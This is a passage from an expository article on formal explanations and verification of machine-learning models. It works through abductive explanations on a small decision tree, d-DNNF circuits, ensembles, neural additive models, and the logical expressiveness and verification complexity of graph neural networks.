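| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 0 | other |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 0 | other |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 0 | other |
| x₂ = 0, x₁ = 1, x₃ = 1, x₄ = 1 | hollyhock |

A plant with all four properties is the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1), which the tree classifies as a hollyhock. Is y = (1, 1, ?, ?) a minimum abductive explanation? In ExplAIner, the query is

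wAXp(x, y) AND NOT ∃z (z ≺ y AND wAXp(x, z)),

where z ≺ y means that z has fewer values than y, and wAXp(x, y) means that y is a weak abductive explanation of x:

Full(x) AND y ⊆ x AND (NOT AllPos(x) OR AllPos(y)) AND (NOT AllNeg(x) OR AllNeg(y)).

Full(x) means that x has no open values.

The program first evaluates wAXp(x, y). The input x is complete, and y agrees with it. Since x is a hollyhock, the program needs to check AllPos(y), ignoring every path that conflicts with y. Only the first path remains, and it outputs "hollyhock", so AllPos(y) is true. The last condition also holds because AllNeg(x) is false.

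It then looks for a smaller explanation z, which could contain at most one of the four values. If z leaves x₁ open, it fails because setting x₁ to 0 changes the output to "other". The only remaining candidate is (1, ?, ?, ?), which fails because a plant with x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0 is not a hollyhock. No smaller explanation exists, so the answer to the query is yes. In a large tree, only this search needs a SAT solver, and one call is enough.

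The partial input (1, ?, 1, 1) is also an abductive explanation, because removing any of its three values would allow the output to change. But it isn't a minimum one, since y specifies only two values. No FOIL formula expresses this distinction for all trees.

Checking an explanation is easier than finding one. For some ExplAIner queries, a program can't compute an answer with polynomially many SAT calls unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which most researchers consider unlikely. Arenas and colleagues therefore defined a smaller language, Opt-FOIL, whose queries have the form

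min[φ, ρ].

The query stands for an x with property φ such that no other x with that property ranks better in the order ρ. The property comes from the quantified layer and the order from the atomic layer. To answer the query, a program finds any x with the property, using at most 2n SAT calls to fix its values one at a time. It then looks for a better one and repeats until none exists. Arenas and colleagues prove that every order the language permits allows only polynomially many improvements in a row, so the total number of calls is polynomial. The order can compare the number of values, or it can ignore a variable such as gender. The property can also require an explanation that two inputs have in common.

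An implementation of a forerunner for decision trees ran in seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of variables. In one tree that classified handwritten digits, it detected that turning one more pixel white changed the classification of an image of a 3.

### How the form of the model matters

The hollyhock model could also be an OR of ANDs, a random forest or a neural network. Audemard and colleagues examined nine questions about such models, including how many inputs are positive and whether increasing a variable can ever turn a positive output negative. All nine take polynomial time for decision trees, but unless P = NP, none do for the six other kinds of model in their study, which include two kinds of neural network.

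Even for a decision tree, verifying that an explanation is a minimum one is coNP-hard. Deciding whether any input is positive, written ∃x Pos(x), is NP-complete for an AND of ORs but takes polynomial time for an OR of ANDs.

Research on *knowledge compilation* looks for forms in which many questions are easy, so that a program can translate a model once and then answer them quickly. One such form is the *d-DNNF circuit* ("deterministic decomposable negation normal form"). It uses AND, OR and NOT with three restrictions:

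- NOT applies only to single variables.
- The parts of an AND have no variables in common ("decomposable").
- At most one part of an OR can be true at a time ("deterministic").

The hollyhock model in this form is

x₁ AND (x₂ OR (NOT x₂ AND x₃ AND x₄)).

To find the share of positive inputs, a program starts with ½ for each variable or negated variable, multiplies at every AND and adds at every OR. This gives ½ × (½ + ½ × ½ × ½) = 5/16, which matches the 5 positive inputs out of 16. Without "NOT x₂", both parts of the OR would be true for the input (1, 1, 1, 1), so the program would count it twice and get 6/16.

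The same calculation decides AllPos, which is true when the result is 1, and AllNeg, which is true when the result is 0. For (1, 1, ?, ?), the program replaces x₁ and x₂ by 1 and NOT x₂ by 0. The result is 1 × (1 + 0 × ½ × ½) = 1, so every completion is positive. For (1, ?, ?, ?), the result is 5/8, so both AllPos and AllNeg are false. Both checks take polynomial time, so ExplAIner's guarantee applies to d-DNNF circuits as well as to decision trees.

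No polynomial-time method can translate every ReLU network into such a circuit unless P = NP. This is because whether any input activates a given unit can be checked quickly on the circuit, but is NP-complete to decide for the network. Some networks may have small circuits, but a user can't assume that a given network does.

Combining simple models can also make checking hard. According to *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), verifying a weak abductive explanation takes polynomial time for one decision tree or one linear model, but is coNP-complete for ensembles of either. Checking remains tractable for a small number of trees but is already intractable for two linear models. A linear model's output depends on whether a weighted sum reaches a threshold. Two linear models with opposite signs can together require the sum to equal an exact value,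 and deciding whether some selection of numbers adds up to a given value is NP-complete.

### Weaker guarantees and simpler networks

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) shows that a guarantee that holds with high probability can be harder to compute than a proof, depending on the question. For a decision tree, a program can find an abductive explanation of one input in polynomial time by starting with all the input's values and removing any that aren't needed to fix the output. If the explanation only has to fix the output with, say, 90 percent probability, the problem becomes NP-hard.

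Adding a value to the explanation can lower the probability that the model gives the same output. Take the model "x₁ OR x₂" and the input (0, 1), which is positive. If the explanation contains no values and all inputs are equally likely, the output is positive with probability 3/4. If it contains only x₁ = 0, the probability falls to 1/2. Removing values one at a time can therefore fail to find the smallest set.

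The result is different for explanations of a model's overall behavior, where the guarantee is an average over all inputs. If a fixed dataset represents the possible inputs, a program can find, in polynomial time, an explanation from which it can't remove any variable, even for a neural network. But the guarantee then applies only to that dataset, so it is more like a score on those inputs than a proof about all possible inputs.

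Restricting the network can make proofs easier. A *neural additive model* computes

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each f is a small network with one input variable. Suppose the output is positive when F(x) is at least 0, and F(x) = 5 for some input. For each variable, a verifier computes how much F could fall if that variable changed. If the four possible losses are 1, 2, 4 and 7, the explanation can leave out the variables with losses of 1 and 2, because they can lower F by at most 3. Leaving out any three variables could lower it by at least 7. A smallest explanation therefore has two values. In general, the number of verifier calls grows only linearly with the number of variables.

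Such models are restrictive because no variable can change another's effect. In November 2026, Refaeli and colleagues published results on models with additional terms that depend on several variables, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂). Even if every term depends on at most a fixed number of variables, finding a smallest sufficient set is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, as it is for neural networks in general. The question is whether there is a small set of values that keeps the output the same for all values of the other variables. Under standard assumptions, polynomially many verifier calls are not enough to answer it.

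They also found two ways to make the problem manageable. One is to limit how much the terms overlap. The other is to require a stronger kind of explanation, which must hold even if each term uses its own value for a shared variable. In their example, two terms share x₂. When x₂ is 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and when it is 1, they are 3 and −2. The sum is always 1, so an explanation can leave x₂ out. But if the terms could use different values of x₂, both could be −2 and the sum would be −4, so an explanation without x₂ fails the stronger requirement. The second method can therefore return a larger explanation than necessary, but it allows each term to be analyzed separately. In experiments on nine benchmarks, the two approaches gave much smaller explanations than earlier algorithms, for models that were more accurate than purely additive ones.

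### Networks that match a logic

Graph neural networks are the clearest case in which the units of a network and the formulas of a description logic provably correspond. Their input is a graph with labeled nodes, so the labels are exact. Each node starts with a vector of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each label. Each layer combines a node's vector with an aggregate of its neighbors' vectors, such as their sum.

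In 2020, Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that such a network can compute any formula of graded modal logic, which is ALCQ under another name. The construction has one unit for each part of the formula. It uses the function clip(z), also called truncated ReLU, which is z between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. For "a sofa next to at least two dogs", or Sofa AND ≥2 nextTo.Dog, two units are enough:

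- h = clip(number of neighbors labeled Dog − 1)
- g = clip(Sofa + h − 1)

The unit h is 1 if two or more dogs are next to a node, and 0 otherwise. The unit g is 1 only if the node is a sofa and h is 1. The network computes NOT by subtracting a value from 1. Each unit is then active exactly when its formula is true, on graphs of any size.

The converse is only partly true, because some of these networks compute properties that no first-order formula can express. For example, clip(number of Dog neighbors − number of Cat neighbors) is 1 exactly when a node has more Dog neighbors than Cat neighbors. But if a first-order formula can express what one of these networks computes, an ALCQ formula can too.

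Cuenca Grau, Feng and Wałęga (2025), in *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic*, obtained an exact match between networks and formulas by restricting the aggregation. If a network counts identical neighbors only up to some fixed number k, an ALCQ formula describes its output exactly. If it ignores repetitions, as it does when it aggregates by taking the maximum, an ALC formula is enough.

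The proof uses the same idea as bisimulation. Such a network gives two nodes the same output if no formula of the logic, up to a certain depth and count, distinguishes them, so its output can be written as an OR over finitely many kinds of node. But this formula may be far too long to read. With two labels and no counting, there are 4 possible vectors at the start, up to 4 × 2⁴ = 64 after one layer, and up to 64 × 2⁶⁴ (about 10²¹) after two, though a trained network may use far fewer.

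Many graph networks also have a *readout*, which adds information about all the nodes to every layer. Barceló and colleagues showed that these networks can compute every formula of C², the part of first-order logic with two variables and counting, but left open whether C² fully captures their logical expressiveness. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) showed in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that the networks are strictly more expressive than C².

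### Verifying graph networks

Translating a graph network into a formula makes it easier to verify a formula that describes it. *A Logic for Reasoning about Aggregate-Combine Graph Neural Networks* (Nunn, Sälzer and colleagues, 2024) shows how to translate a broad class of networks efficiently into a logic that can compare counts, as in "more dogs than cats". If N is the formula for a unit and C is its description, the two match exactly when both "N AND NOT C" and "C AND NOT N" are unsatisfiable. Satisfiability in this logic is PSPACE-complete, so a program can check a description on graphs of every size using polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time.

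*On Counting Graphs for Modal Logic with Counting* (2026) studies the related problem of how hard it is to count the graphs of a given size that satisfy such a formula. Counting the graphs of that size that satisfy "N AND NOT C" would show how many are exceptions to the description, rather than only whether there are any.

The complexity of verification depends on details of the network that have little to do with the description. Sälzer reviews proven results on the basic question of whether any graph activates a network's output, and adds the result in the last row of the table. All the networks in the table that use exact arithmetic add up the vectors of neighboring nodes.

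| Network | Graphs | Does any graph activate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, truncated ReLU | finitely many node labels | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact arithmetic, ordinary ReLU | finitely many node labels | undecidable |
| Exact arithmetic, truncated ReLU, sums over neighbors and over all nodes in the same layer | finitely many node labels | undecidable |
| Finite precision, neighbors only | directed | PSPACE-complete |
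| Finite precision, with readout | directed | NExpTime-complete |
| Exact arithmetic, truncated ReLU | at most three neighbors per node, any fractions as labels | NExpTime-complete |

In the last row, a single label can be a fraction with so many digits that it encodes the entire memory of a computer at one moment. Sälzer uses this to represent a computation of exponential length as a tree of nodes. Each node stores the beginning and end of one stretch of the computation, and its two children do the same for the two halves of that stretch. The network only has to check that neighboring nodes agree, which takes polynomially many layers. The idea for the proof came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

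Networks used in practice have finite precision, so the undecidable cases don't apply to them directly. A verifier can always reach an answer for these networks, but in the worst case this can take exponential time or longer.
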